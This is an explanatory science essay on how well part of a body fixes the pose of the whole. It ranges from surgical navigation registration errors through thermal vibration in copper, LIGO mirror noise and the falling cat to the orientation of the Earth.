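Surgical researchers have compared the formula with real errors many times, often on phantoms, which are artificial stand-ins for a patient. In *Experimental validation of predicted application accuracies for computer-assisted (CAS) intraoperative navigation*, Perwög, Bardosi and Freysinger (2017) used a plastic skull and an anatomical specimen, both with titanium screws as markers, and a volunteer with only anatomical landmarks. They lined up each head with its CT scan using 3, 5, 7 or 9 markers, ten times for each number, and then measured the error at 10 or 11 targets. The table gives the mean errors in millimetres.

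| Head | Measured | Formula | Formula plus error in locating the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic skull | 0.88 | 0.74 | 1.30 |
| Anatomical specimen | 0.81 | 0.99 | 1.40 |
| Volunteer | 2.30 | 1.86 | 3.40 |

The formula's predicted errors are within about a quarter of the measured ones, but this agreement is partly luck, because the measured errors include the error in locating the target and the formula leaves it out. When Perwög and colleagues added it, the predictions were too high by about half for two of the heads and by more for the specimen. They also had to discard the volunteer's results for 7 and 9 markers because the landmarks had shifted by up to 10 mm. The volunteer's head was only taped to the table and had probably moved.

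In *Point-based rigid registration*, West and Fitzpatrick (2000) compared theory with scans of 86 patients who had markers implanted in their skulls. The predicted and observed errors had visibly different distributions, but the predictions still separated large errors from small ones well. A phantom study, *Fiducial markers configuration optimization in image-guided surgery*, found that the average predicted error was about 86 per cent of the actual average, but that the predictions varied far less than the actual errors, with a standard deviation only 7 per cent as large. The formula gives an average, and the error of a single fit can be much smaller or larger. Wang and colleagues calculated that, for evenly spread markers, the standard deviation of the squared orientation error is about 80 per cent of its mean, however many markers are used.

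The evidence on marker spread is fairly consistent. In the same phantom study, spreading the markers out cut the mean error by 30 per cent compared with clustering them. Wang and colleagues built eight tracking tools with four markers each and tested them alongside two commercial ones. The predicted orientation error, which differed between tools only because of the marker layout, correlated above 0.98 with the measured error in all four experiments. Ten tools is a small sample, and a correlation tests the ranking of the errors rather than their absolute size. In their simulations, where the noise met the assumptions by design, the predicted and simulated errors agreed in size to within 5 per cent on average.

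Results conflict on whether more markers reduce the error. In simulations by Perwög and colleagues with randomly placed markers, the mean error fell from 2.09 mm with three markers to 0.73 mm with five and 0.44 mm with nine. The drop from three to five markers was 65 per cent, compared with 23 per cent under the square-root rule, presumably because three random points often lie close to a line. Hwang, Kang and Kim (2019), in *Errors according to the number of registered markers used in navigation-assisted surgery*, found no such improvement on five model jaws. At the head of the condyle, where the jaw meets the skull, one navigation system had mean errors of 1.66, 1.70, 1.45, 1.68 and 1.50 mm with three to seven markers. Under the square-root rule, the error would have fallen by about a third from three markers to seven if the spread had stayed the same.

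This is only weak evidence against the formula. Each number of markers had its own layout, so number and spread changed together. The measured errors also included scanning and probe-placement errors, which extra markers can't reduce. Hwang and colleagues suggest that errors were larger at the condyle than at the angle of the jaw because of distance from the markers, which fits the d²/f² terms. The experiment does show that adding markers stops helping once other errors dominate.

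### A close fit can still be wrong

A close fit between the reference shape and the measured particles can be a misleading guide to the pose's accuracy. Fitzpatrick and colleagues found that the fit is generally least accurate near the markers that line up most closely. If three markers are close together and a fourth is far away, the fourth has so much influence on the rotation that the fit follows its sideways errors almost exactly. The fourth marker then lines up well because the fit has reproduced its errors.

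The average misfit does reveal the size of the noise. The course notes in MPHY0026's *Registration Metrics* give the relation

⟨FRE²⟩ = (1 − 2/N) ⟨FLE²⟩,

where FRE is the root-mean-square distance between matched markers after the fit. With three markers, the squared misfit is only a third of the squared noise, so a fit to a few particles looks better than the data deserve. The notes also cite a proof by Fitzpatrick that, when the noise is independent and Gaussian, the misfit in a particular trial is uncorrelated with the error at the target. Someone looking at one chunk of the cube can therefore estimate how large their error is likely to be, but not whether this particular estimate is a good one. They can learn more about that by comparing it with an estimate from another chunk.

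### Noise that differs by particle or direction

Camera-based trackers are usually less accurate in depth than across the field of view, and anatomical landmarks are harder to pinpoint than screws. Perwög and colleagues describe two later formulas that account for these differences. Wiles's formula covers noise that differs by direction, and Danilchenko's also allows any weighting of the markers in the fit.

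The calculation no longer splits neatly into position and rotation, but the principle is the same. Let Cᵢ be the 3 × 3 covariance matrix of particle i's error, and let Jᵢ be the 3 × 6 matrix that turns a small error in the six pose numbers into a displacement of that particle. If the fit weights each particle by Cᵢ⁻¹, the covariance matrix of the pose is approximately

P = (Σᵢ JᵢᵀCᵢ⁻¹Jᵢ)⁻¹.

The expected squared error at a target is the trace of JPJᵀ, where J is the same kind of matrix for the target. When every Cᵢ equals σ² times the identity matrix, this reduces to the 1998 formula.

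In the experiments by Perwög and colleagues, the corrections made little difference to the predictions. For the plastic skull, the original formula and Wiles's version both predicted 0.74 mm, and the measured error with a direction-weighted fit was 0.75 mm. For the volunteer, the weighted fit raised the measured error from 2.30 to 5.67 mm, while both corrected formulas predicted less than 2 mm. A weighted fit needs an estimate of each marker's noise in every direction, and ten repetitions may have been too few to provide one.

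In *Fiducial optimization for minimal target registration error in image-guided neurosurgery*, Shamir, Joskowicz and Shoshan (2012) estimated the target error by simulation rather than with a formula, using localisation errors from real data. In five brain surgery patients, using these estimates to choose the landmarks and the position of one marker reduced the average error from 4.7 to 3.2 mm.

Copper needs much less correction. The symmetry of its lattice makes an interior atom's thermal motion equally large along all three axes. Surface atoms move more, but they make up less than one in a million of the atoms in a corner chunk with 1 mm sides.

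### How large a subset has to be

How precisely a subset of an object's particles gives its pose depends on their arrangement as well as their number. The chair example is usually stated as any large subset giving the pose, so "large" has to mean more than numerous. For example, a sliver of copper 10 micrometres thick that runs the whole length of one edge of the cube has as many atoms as a compact chunk 0.1 mm wide at the corner. The sliver is a hundred times longer, but the prediction from it for the diagonally opposite corner is about six times worse, because the sliver barely constrains the rotation about its long axis. For the other end of the sliver's own edge, its prediction is over a hundred times better than the chunk's.

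A precise version has to specify a tolerance and a distance. Suppose the observer wants an expected error no greater than δ at every point within a distance D of the subset's centroid. Let f be the smallest of the subset's three root-mean-square distances from its principal axes. The subset is large enough if

N ≥ (σ²/δ²) × (3 + 2D²/f²).

When the subset is much smaller than the distance over which it must predict, the last term dominates, and √N × f must be at least roughly 1.4 Dσ/δ. A compact part can meet this requirement despite its small spread if it has a very large number of atoms, but a straight row of atoms has f = 0 and cannot meet it with any number.

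When σ is 10 picometres and the tolerance is one micrometre, three atoms at three corners of the cube, no two on the same edge, are a large subset because their positions determine every point of the cube to within about 20 picometres. A hundred neighbouring atoms at one corner are not a large subset, because the pose recovered from them is off by about 60 micrometres at the far corner.

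## Allowing for thermal vibration

Heat keeps the copper atoms vibrating, so even an observer with perfect instruments would find them slightly away from their places in the reference shape. So far we have treated these displacements as independent, which gave an absurdly precise pose for a chunk one millimetre wide. The real precision depends on how far each atom moves and how much of that movement it shares with its neighbours.

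### How far a copper atom moves

Physicists measure the vibration by diffraction. They send a beam of X-rays, neutrons or electrons into the crystal, and each plane of atoms reflects a little of it. At certain angles, the waves from successive planes arrive in step and add up to a bright beam. An atom that has moved off its plane reflects a wave slightly out of step, so vibration weakens the bright beams and spreads the missing intensity into a faint glow between them. For planes a distance d apart, the fraction of the intensity that remains is

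exp(−4π²⟨u²⟩/d²),

where ⟨u²⟩ is an atom's mean squared displacement along one axis. Crystallographers usually quote it as B = 8π²⟨u²⟩, which they call the Debye–Waller factor. In copper at room temperature, vibration costs the beam from planes 209 picometres apart about 6 per cent of its intensity, and the beam from planes 90 picometres apart about 29 per cent. Comparing such beams gives ⟨u²⟩.

Peng, Ren and colleagues (1996), in *Debye-Waller Factors and Absorptive Scattering Factors of Elemental Crystals*, calculated B for 44 elements from crystal vibration frequencies that other groups had measured with neutrons. For copper at 280 kelvin they give 0.526 square ångströms, with a typical accuracy of 2 to 3 per cent. This corresponds to a root-mean-square displacement of 8.2 picometres along each axis. The squared displacement is proportional to temperature in this range, so at 300 kelvin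 the root-mean-square displacement is about 8.5 picometres, or 3 per cent of the distance between neighbouring atoms.

A more direct measurement agrees. Hubert, Roemer and Beanland (2018), in *Structure refinement from 'Digital' Large Angle Convergent Beam Electron Diffraction Patterns*, recorded about 120 electron diffraction patterns from a thin copper specimen and adjusted B until simulated patterns matched the recorded ones. Copper suits this test because the symmetry of its lattice fixes every atom's average position, leaving vibration as the only unknown property of the crystal. They repeated the measurement at temperatures up to 753 kelvin, and their values of B matched decades of X-ray and other data.

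### Neighbouring atoms move together

If each atom vibrated independently by 8.5 picometres, the σ/√N rule would apply. Half of the cube contains 4.2 × 10²² atoms, so the average of their positions would be off by only

8.5 × 10⁻¹² / √(4.2 × 10²²) ≈ 4 × 10⁻²³ metres.

The real error is far larger, because an atom that moves to the right pushes its neighbour to the right as well.

Physicists can detect this shared movement by comparing diffraction with X-ray absorption. Vila, Rehr and colleagues explain in *Theoretical X-Ray Absorption Debye-Waller Factors* that diffraction depends on how far each atom strays from its own site, whereas X-ray absorption depends on how the distance between two atoms varies. An atom that absorbs an X-ray emits an electron, whose wave bounces off the neighbouring atoms and returns. The returning wave changes how strongly the atom absorbs X-rays, so the absorption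 spectrum contains information about the distances to the neighbours. Two atoms that move in step stay the same distance apart, so their shared movement affects diffraction but not absorption.

*On EXAFS Debye-Waller factor and recent advances* (Fornasini and Grisenti, 2015) reports a correlation of 0.46 at 300 kelvin between the motions of neighbouring copper atoms along the line joining them. A correlation of zero would mean the atoms move independently, and one would mean they move perfectly in step. The distance between two neighbours would vary by about 12 picometres if they moved independently, but the correlation reduces this to about 9. In germanium and similar crystals, where each atom has only four neighbours, the correlation is about 0.8. It is lower in copper because each atom has twelve neighbours and can't move in step with all of them at once.

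In an elastic solid, the correlation between atoms falls only in inverse proportion to distance. If it vanished a few atoms away, a correlation of 0.46 between neighbours would do little harm. For copper's stiffness, elasticity theory predicts about 0.4 between neighbours, close to the measured value, and about 0.04 at ten times the distance. (The decline is less regular at short range, where Fornasini and Grisenti found second neighbours less correlated than third or fourth ones.) For atoms a centimetre apart, the predicted correlation is about 10⁻⁸.

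Even that small a correlation limits how much averaging can reduce the error. When N displacements have an average correlation c with one another, their mean has a variance of roughly σ²(1/N + c). For half the cube, 1/N is about 2 × 10⁻²³, and c is more than 10¹⁴ times larger. The error is therefore about σ√c, or 10⁻¹⁵ metres, and measuring more atoms in the same half would not reduce it.

### The energy of a stretching cube

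The elastic modes give the same result more directly. In the cube's slowest modes, large regions move as units. In one, the two halves move apart and back together nearly 200,000 times a second. In the fastest modes, neighbouring atoms move in opposite directions. Each atom's motion is the sum of its motions in all the modes.

Averaging over a part removes the modes with short wavelengths, because they move about as many atoms one way as the other. It leaves the modes with wavelengths at least as long as the part, which displace the whole part at once. These long modes contribute very little to a single atom's movement. In Peter Debye's standard approximation for a metal, modes with wavelengths shorter than about 40 nanometres account for 99 per cent of an atom's squared displacement.

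The size of the long waves follows from equipartition, a result in statistical physics. In thermal equilibrium, each mode stores an average elastic energy of kT/2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature, kT is 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A cube with side L and stiffness E (Young's modulus, about 120 gigapascals for copper) needs an energy of ½ELx² to stretch by a length x. Setting this equal to kT/2 gives

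x = √(kT/(EL)) ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres.

This is the typical change in the distance between opposite faces. The centres of the two halves are half as far apart, so the distance between them changes by about half as much, or 10⁻¹⁵ metres. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because other modes shift the halves by similar amounts. Still, it is over ten million times larger than the figure for independent atoms, and roughly the width of a proton.

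A vibrating cube is never exactly rigid, so its pose needs a definition. The least-squares fit to all its atoms is a natural choice. Internal vibration doesn't affect the position defined this way, because forces between atoms can't move the centre of mass. The error of 10⁻¹⁵ metres is therefore the difference between the position fitted to each half and the position fitted to the whole cube.

### Smaller chunks

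The same formula gives the position error of a smaller chunk if its side a replaces L. If the atoms' errors were independent, the position error would shrink as a^(−3/2), but it shrinks only as a^(−1/2). Doubling the chunk's width gives an observer eight times as many atoms but reduces the position error by a factor of only 1.4.

Orientation matters more for predicting distant points. Twisting a chunk by a small angle θ relative to the surrounding metal takes an energy of about ½Ea³θ², so thermal vibration twists it by about

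θ = √(kT/(Ea³)).

For a chunk 10 nanometres across, this is 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ radians. A fuller calculation, for a ball of the same volume deep inside the metal, gives 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ radians. The opposite corner of the cube is 17 millimetres away, so an observer of this chunk would get its position wrong by about 3 micrometres.

| Side of chunk | Error in position | Error in orientation (radians) | Error at the far corner | The same, if atoms vibrated independently |
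|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 nm | 6 pm | 6 × 10⁻³ | 0.1 mm | 0.06 mm |
| 10 nm | 2 pm | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 µm | 0.2 µm |
| 100 nm | 0.6 pm | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 µm | 0.7 nm |
| 1 µm | 0.2 pm | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 nm | 2 pm |
| 1 mm | 0.006 pm | 6 × 10⁻¹² | 0.1 pm | 6 × 10⁻⁸ pm |

The two estimates nearly agree for the smallest chunk, because it is only a few atoms wide, but they differ by a factor of more than a million for the largest. With vibration included, an observer needs a chunk about 5 micrometres wide, instead of 150 nanometres, to place the far corner to within one atomic spacing.

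The chair argument still holds by a wide margin after this correction. An observer of a chunk one millimetre wide, with a thousandth of the cube's volume, can predict the position of the far corner to a tenth of a picometre. A single atom at that corner moves by more than 8 picometres, so the prediction is for the average position of the region around the corner. The shared waves are a bigger problem for mediation, because they leave the parts correlated after the pose is known.

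### Chains, sheets and blocks

Distant parts of the cube agree this well partly because the cube is three-dimensional. To see why, we group the waves in a solid by wavelength and compare each group with the one whose waves are twice as long. A longer wave bends the material more gently, so with the same thermal energy, a wave twice as long has four times the squared amplitude. Doubling the wavelength also divides the number of different waves that fit into the object by two in a chain, four in a sheet and eight in a block.

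In a block, each doubling therefore contributes half as much to the squared displacement as the one before, and the total stays bounded as the block grows. In a sheet, every doubling contributes the same amount, so the total grows with the logarithm of the sheet's size. In a chain, each doubling contributes twice as much as the one before, and the total grows in proportion to the chain's length.

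Rudolf Peierls gave a simpler argument for the chain in 1934, which Illing, Fritschi and colleagues (2015) retell in *Mermin-Wagner fluctuations in 2D amorphous solids*. If the distance between neighbouring particles fluctuates by ξ, the distance between second neighbours fluctuates by √2 ξ, because it is the sum of two independent gaps. The distance across N gaps fluctuates by √N ξ. In a block, many routes connect any two particles. The fluctuations along each route must add up to the same displacement, so they can't accumulate freely.

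The simplest models of this kind connect particles with identical springs and let each particle move along one axis. If the distance between two particles joined by a single spring fluctuates by 9 picometres, we can calculate the fluctuation between two particles one centimetre (about 39 million atomic spacings) apart.

| Arrangement | How the squared fluctuation grows | Fluctuation across 1 cm |
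|---|---|---|
| Chain | in proportion to length | 56 nm |
| Square sheet | with the logarithm of length | 22 pm |
| Cubic block | levels off | 6 pm |

The chain's fluctuation is about 220 atomic spacings, so an observer at one end could not tell which lattice position an atom at the other end occupies. At this size, an observer could predict an atom's position in the sheet nearly as well as in the block. The sheet's fluctuation would reach one atomic spacing only if the sheet were more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ atoms wide.

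The slow growth in sheets is known as Mermin–Wagner fluctuations, after David Mermin and Herbert Wagner, who published the underlying theorem in 1966. It barely affects orientation, because a long wave moves neighbouring atoms by nearly the same amount and so hardly turns the line between them. Observers of different chunks of a very large sheet would therefore agree about its orientation, but their estimates of its position would slowly diverge as the distance between the chunks increased.

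### Measuring the fluctuations with plastic beads

Illing and colleagues cite other researchers' calculations that an atomic sheet such as graphene would have to be of cosmological size to show the effect clearly, so they used colloids, which are microscopic beads suspended in liquid. The interactions between beads have about the same energy as those between atoms, but the beads are 10,000 to a million times farther apart. This makes a sheet of beads at least 10⁸ times softer than a sheet of atoms, so room temperature is enough to produce visible waves.

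Their crystal was a single layer of polystyrene beads, 4.5 micrometres in diameter, settled at the bottom surface of a hanging water droplet. The beads contained iron oxide, and a magnetic field made them repel one another. Increasing the field had the same effect as cooling the crystal. The group used a video microscope to track about 3,000 of the several hundred thousand beads to within about 50 nanometres. For comparison, they also made a similar layer with two sizes of bead, which forms a disordered solid (a glass), and a three-dimensional glass of more than a billion beads.

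In the flat crystal, the beads' mean squared displacement kept growing over time, although every tracked bead kept its place among its neighbours. Illing and colleagues subtracted the average motion of each bead's nearest neighbours from the bead's own motion. The remaining displacement stayed bounded, so the growth came from neighbouring beads drifting together. The directions between neighbours also stayed ordered. In the three-dimensional glass, the subtraction made little difference.

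*Long Wavelength Fluctuations and the Glass Transition in 2D and 3D* (Vivek, Kelleher and colleagues, 2016) reports much the same result in two other flat systems, a layer of hard silica beads on a glass slip and a layer of softer plastic beads between oil and water. The researchers watched each layer for about ten hours and compared it with earlier data from a three-dimensional sample. As the flat samples approached the density at which they would stop flowing, neighbouring beads increasingly moved in parallel. In the three-dimensional sample, this correlation was small and did not grow. Most of the difference between two and three dimensions disappeared when the researchers measured each bead's motion relative to its neighbours. The effect was stronger in the soft layer than in the hard one.

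Gilles Tarjus called both experiments convincing in his commentary, *Glass transitions may be similar in 2 and 3 dimensions, after all* (Tarjus, 2017). They are good evidence that beads drift together over long distances in flat solids but barely do in three-dimensional ones. The evidence for the logarithm itself comes from simulations of between 1,000 and 16,000 hard discs, in which Illing and colleagues found that displacement rose linearly with the logarithm of the system's width. Motion relative to neighbours did not depend on the width. Illing and colleagues knew of no direct measurement of the logarithmic growth in a crystal at the time.

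When Illing and colleagues put the beads on a solid plate instead of a water surface, between 1 and 3 per cent of them accidentally stuck to it, and the long-range drifting disappeared. A thin film attached to a rigid support should therefore keep its position much better than a free one.

### DNA and steel wire

A real thread can also bend, unlike a chain of particles confined to a line. Its persistence length, P, measures how well it keeps its direction. The average cosine of the angle between the thread's directions at two points a distance s apart along the thread is exp(−s/P). The thread is therefore nearly straight over distances much shorter than P, and its directions at points much farther apart than P are almost uncorrelated.

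For a round thread with diameter d and stiffness E, the persistence length is

P = πEd⁴/(64kT).

DNA is about 2 nanometres thick and has a persistence length of about 50 nanometres. The DNA in the largest human chromosome would be 8 or 9 centimetres long if stretched out, which is well over a million persistence lengths. From the position and direction of a short piece, an observer could predict the next few dozen nanometres of the molecule but nothing about the direction of the far end. A long DNA molecule therefore has no single pose that its parts encode.

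A steel wire 1 millimetre thick has a persistence length P of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ metres, or 250 light years. Thermal vibration bends a one-metre piece by about a billionth of a radian. Most of the difference between steel and DNA comes from thickness, because P is proportional to the fourth power of thickness. The wire is 500,000 times thicker than DNA, which makes P larger by a factor of 6 × 10²², and the stiffer material accounts for the remaining factor of nearly 800. A copper thread as thin as DNA would have a persistence length of only about 20 micrometres.

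Errors grow with length in a wire, as they do in a chain, but each link of the wire is a solid disc of metal with a huge number of atoms. Thermal vibration therefore can't prevent an everyday wire from having a single pose, and handling and gravity bend it far more than heat does.

### The surface of a mirror

Gravitational-wave detectors provide the best measurements of how the position of one patch differs from the position of the whole body. LIGO, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory, reflects laser light between mirrors four kilometres apart to detect tiny changes in the distance between them. Each mirror is a 40-kilogram cylinder of silica glass 34 centimetres across, according to *The Advanced LIGO Gravitational Wave Detector* (2011). A passing gravitational wave changes the distance between the mirrors as whole bodies, but the laser measures only the position of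 the patch of surface it falls on.

As Levin explains in *Internal thermal noise in the LIGO test masses*, the mirror's measured position is an average over the laser spot, weighted toward the brighter parts. Levin found a simple way to calculate how much this average fluctuates. The method calculates how much heat the mirror's internal friction would produce if an oscillating force pressed on the surface, spread in the same pattern as the laser light. Friction and thermal vibration have the same microscopic cause, so the amount of heat determines how much the average fluctuates.

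For friction spread evenly through the glass, Levin's formula for the noise at frequency f is approximately

S ≈ 0.24 φ × kT/(E r₀) × 1/f,

where r₀ is the radius of the laser spot and φ is a measure of the friction. The middle factor is the squared stretch of the copper cube, with the spot's radius in place of the cube's side. For the early mirror design that Levin considered, with a spot radius of 1.56 centimetres and φ of one ten-millionth, the result at 100 hertz corresponds to 3 × 10⁻²⁰ metres in a frequency band one hertz wide. An older method, which adds up the contributions of about 30 elastic modes, gave nearly the same answer.

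At any one instant, the same surface patch is displaced by roughly √(kT/(E r₀)), or 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres. Most of this motion is at the frequencies of the mirror's elastic modes, the lowest of which is about 6,000 hertz. LIGO is used to detect signals at lower frequencies, so these vibrations can be filtered out. An observer of the copper cube could likewise improve an estimate by watching for longer than a few millionths of a second, provided the cube wasn't moving.

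In the real detectors, the noise comes mainly from the reflective coating, a stack of thin layers with more internal friction than the glass. *Strain sensitivity enhancement in a Grover-Michelson interferometer* (2025) uses an estimate of 1.13 × 10⁻²⁰ metres for the mirrors' total thermal noise during LIGO's fourth observing run, at 100 hertz in a one-hertz band. Direct measurements broadly support the theory, though not in every detail. *Direct Observation of Broadband Coating Thermal Noise in a Suspended Interferometer* reports coating noise in a working interferometer at the level expected from how quickly coated samples stop ringing. But *Direct Measurement of Coating Thermal Noise in Optical Resonators* (Gras, 2018) found that the noise of a standard coating did not vary with frequency as expected.

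As with copper, the fluctuation depends on the size of the patch. When the friction is in the coating, the fluctuation is inversely proportional to the radius of the laser spot, so doubling the radius halves the noise (*Low thermal noise mirror coatings utilising titanium dioxide and germanium dioxide mixtures*, 2025). The same paper describes a new coating with 25 per cent less noise than the present one. Thermal noise still seriously limits the detectors. According to *LIGO A♯* (2026), a design for a future upgrade, the coating noise at 100 hertz would be about 3.5 times the quantum noise of the light unless the coatings improve beyond those planned for the next stage.

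### Melting

Heating the copper cube makes its atoms vibrate more, but the effect on the pose is modest until the metal melts. If the squared displacement stayed proportional to temperature, an atom just below copper's melting point of 1,358 kelvin would move by about 18 picometres along each axis, or 31 picometres in all. The actual movement is somewhat larger, because the forces between atoms become less spring-like as the displacements grow. The metal also becomes softer. Together, these changes make the errors in the pose perhaps two or three times as large as at room temperature.

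A displacement of 31 picometres is 12 per cent of the distance between neighbouring atoms. A rule of thumb that goes back to Frederick Lindemann in 1910 is that solids melt when this proportion reaches roughly a tenth. Once copper has melted, an atom typically wanders a full atomic spacing within a few trillionths of a second. The liquid has no lasting stiffness against changes of shape, so no restoring force keeps one region in a fixed place relative to another. An observer of one chunk can then no longer use the reference shape to work out where the atoms in any other chunk are.

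Lindemann's rule needs modifying for flat crystals, because the displacement in a large enough sheet passes any threshold while the sheet is still solid. Illing and colleagues explain that the rule works if it uses each particle's motion relative to its neighbours. Flat crystals also melt in two steps. At the lower temperature, the lattice positions in distant regions stop matching, but the rows of particles still point in roughly the same directions. An observer of one region could still estimate the sheet's orientation until further heating destroyed this alignment too.

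## Allowing for deformation

Thermal vibration moves the two halves of the copper cube by only about 10⁻¹⁵ metres relative to each other. The cube expands by far more than that in a slightly warmer room, and its own weight compresses it by far more too. These changes last, so an observer can't average them away by measuring more atoms or watching for longer.

### Warming, weight and pressure

Copper expands by about 17 millionths of its length for each kelvin of warming. Suppose two observers use a reference shape measured at 300 kelvin, and the cube is now at 301. The centre of each half is 2.5 mm from the cube's centre in the reference shape, but is now 42 nanometres farther out. Because both observers still use 2.5 mm, the one observing the left half places the cube's centre 42 nanometres too far to the left, and the one observing the right half places it 42 nanometres too far to the right.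 They disagree by about 85 nanometres, nearly a hundred million times the disagreement caused by vibration. A warming of 12 billionths of a kelvin would cause as much disagreement as vibration does.

The effect of weight is smaller. When the cube stands on a table, its height shrinks by

ρgL²/(2E) ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹¹ metres,

where ρ is the density of copper and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Compared with a reference shape measured in free fall, the centres of the upper and lower halves are about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ metres closer together.

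| Cause | Disagreement between observers of the two halves |
|---|---|
| Thermal vibration | 10⁻¹⁵ m |
| The cube's own weight | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ m |
| A squeeze of one newton, about the weight of a small apple | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ m |
| Warming by 1 K | 8.5 × 10⁻⁸ m |

Vibration exceeds thermal expansion and sag only in very small objects. In a copper cube, expansion from 1 K of warming exceeds vibration if the cube is wider than about 50 nm, and sag does if it is wider than about 0.2 mm.

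An observer who sees only half of the cube can correct for uniform expansion, because the distances between atoms in that half grow in the same proportion as those in the rest of the cube. The observer then fits seven numbers instead of six, adding a scale factor to the pose.

Uneven changes are harder to correct. If the top face is one kelvin warmer than the bottom, it becomes longer and the cube bends. The left and right halves then differ in orientation by about 8 millionths of a radian. The two observers can each measure their own half perfectly and still disagree, and it isn't obvious what the orientation of the whole cube is.

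### A bent body has no single orientation

Exactly one rotation takes a rigid body from its reference orientation to its current one. But no rigid rotation connects two different shapes, as *Three Easy Pieces (in tribute to Roman Jackiw)* (2019) points out, so stating how far a deformable body has turned requires a convention.

For example, suppose someone glues the bottom of the cube to a table and pushes the top face sideways by a ten-thousandth of the cube's height. The horizontal edges don't turn, the upright edges turn by 10⁻⁴ radians, and a least-squares fit to all the atoms gives a rotation of half that. Each answer is a reasonable orientation for the cube, and they differ by no more than 10⁻⁴ radians, the size of the deformation. The same is true of other compact solids, because if every part has turned by nearly the same angle, any convention that follows one part or averages over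 many gives nearly that angle too.

For thin objects, we have to measure deformation by how far the parts have turned relative to one another, because small strains can add up to a large bend. When a steel ruler 30 cm long and 0.5 mm thick bends enough to stretch its outer surface by 0.1%, one end turns by nearly 70° relative to the other.

Some common conventions are unsuitable for a cube. Physicists often describe the orientation of an irregular body by its principal axes of inertia, the axes about which it can spin without wobbling. A cube has the same moment of inertia about every axis through its centre, so every such axis is a principal axis. After the sideways push, however slight, two of the principal axes lie at about 45° to the faces, although no part of the cube has turned nearly that far. *Gauge Symmetry in Shape Dynamics* (2022) notes that conventions based on eigenvalues need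 patching where two eigenvalues cross.

### The Eckart and Tisserand conventions

Chemists usually use a convention named after Carl Eckart. Let aᵢ be the place of atom i in the reference shape and rᵢ its current place, both measured from the centre of mass, in a frame that turns with the molecule. If mᵢ is the atom's mass, the Eckart frame is oriented so that

Σ mᵢ aᵢ × rᵢ = 0.

In other words, the displacements of the atoms, weighted by mass, add up to no overall rotation relative to the reference shape.

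The least-squares fit gives the same condition. If we turn the fitted reference shape by a small angle about some axis, the total squared error changes in proportion to the component of this sum along that axis. At the best fit, no small turn can reduce the error, so the sum must be zero. The pose used so far is therefore the Eckart pose, apart from the mass weights, which hardly matter in copper. *Vibrational infrared and Raman spectra of the methanol molecule* (2026) solves the condition with quaternions, as Horn's method does.

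The Eckart frame minimizes the coupling between rotation and vibration, according to *Application of the Eckart frame to soft matter* (2017), which applies the frame to star-shaped polymers in a flowing liquid. Its drawback is that it depends on the reference shape. That shape is easy to choose for a stiff object, but a floppy polymer has many plausible ones, and each gives a different frame.

Astronomers often use a convention named after Félix Tisserand, which needs no reference shape. Ragazzo, Boué and colleagues (2021), in *Librations of a body composed of a deformable mantle*, define the Tisserand frame as the one in which the body's total angular momentum is zero. To find how fast the frame turns, they solve

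π = Iω

for the angular velocity ω, where π is the body's angular momentum and I is its current moment of inertia. They treat ω as the body's average angular velocity. Adding up the rotation over time then gives the orientation.

The Eckart orientation therefore depends only on where the atoms are now, whereas the Tisserand orientation also depends on the path they took to get there. So in a stiff body, an observer can work out the Eckart orientation from the current state of one part, as redundancy requires, but generally also needs a record of the earlier motion to work out the Tisserand orientation.

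### The falling cat

A cat dropped upside down turns over in the air, although it has nothing to push against and its angular momentum stays close to zero. According to *Topological phase effects* (2010), the main difficulty in calculating this turn is defining the cat's orientation.

A simple model shows how it works. The cat has a front part and a rear part of equal mass, which can twist relative to each other about a common axis. The mass of the rear part is at a fixed distance b from the axis, and the mass of the front part is at a distance a, which the cat can change by stretching out or pulling in its legs. When the front twists by an angle θ relative to the rear, zero angular momentum requires the rear to turn the other way by

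θ × a²/(a² + b²).

*Schrodinger's cat versus Darwin* (2009) uses the same expression. The model cat can now turn itself in four steps.

1. With its front legs stretched out so that a = 2b, it twists its front by 90°. The rear turns back by 72°.
2. It pulls in its front legs until a = b/2, which causes no rotation.
3. It untwists by 90°. The rear turns forward by 18°.
4. It stretches out its front legs again.

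The cat is back in its original shape but has turned by 54°. The angle depends only on the sequence of shapes, not on how fast the cat moves through them. *Schrodinger's cat versus Darwin* also cites high-speed films made by Donald McDonald in 1960, in which a real cat turned over in an eighth of a second, within the first eight centimetres of its fall.

The model cat has rotated by 54° between start and finish. Its shape is the same at both times, so only one rotation fits. The Tisserand frame, however, hasn't turned, because the angular momentum was zero throughout.

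In a stiff solid, the two conventions differ much less. A cycle of small shape changes, each of relative size ε, turns the body by roughly ε² radians at most. For a compact solid that strains by one part in 100,000, this is about 10⁻¹⁰ radians per cycle. Rotations in the same direction could still add up over many cycles, so the Tisserand frame can drift away from the material over a long time.

### The orientation of the Earth

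Geodesists, who measure the shape and rotation of the Earth, face all these problems at once. They work out the planet's orientation from stations fixed to its crust, which deforms constantly. Their reference shape is the International Terrestrial Reference Frame (ITRF), which lists the stations' positions and describes how each station moves.

Altamimi, Rebischung and colleagues (2023), in *ITRF2020*, describe a version with 1,835 stations at 1,243 sites. It combines four techniques.

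- Global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS, send signals to receivers on the ground.
- In very long baseline interferometry (VLBI), widely separated radio telescopes time the arrival of the same signals from distant galaxies.
- In satellite laser ranging (SLR), ground stations time laser pulses that bounce off satellites.
- In the DORIS system, satellites measure the Doppler shift of radio signals from ground beacons.

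Altamimi and colleagues fit each daily, weekly or single-session set of station positions to the long-term frame with seven numbers, six for the pose and one for scale. An observer of a warmed copper cube would make the same correction.

A fixed list of positions would soon be out of date. Suppose one observer uses only stations on the Australian plate and another uses only stations on the Pacific plate. The two plates turn relative to each other by 1.08° per million years in the model of Kreemer, Blewitt and Klein (2014), in *A geodetic plate motion and Global Strain Rate Model*. With fixed reference positions, the observers' estimates of the Earth's orientation would drift apart by about 3,900 microarcseconds a year, or up to 12 cm on the ground. (There are 3.6 billion microarcseconds in a degree.)

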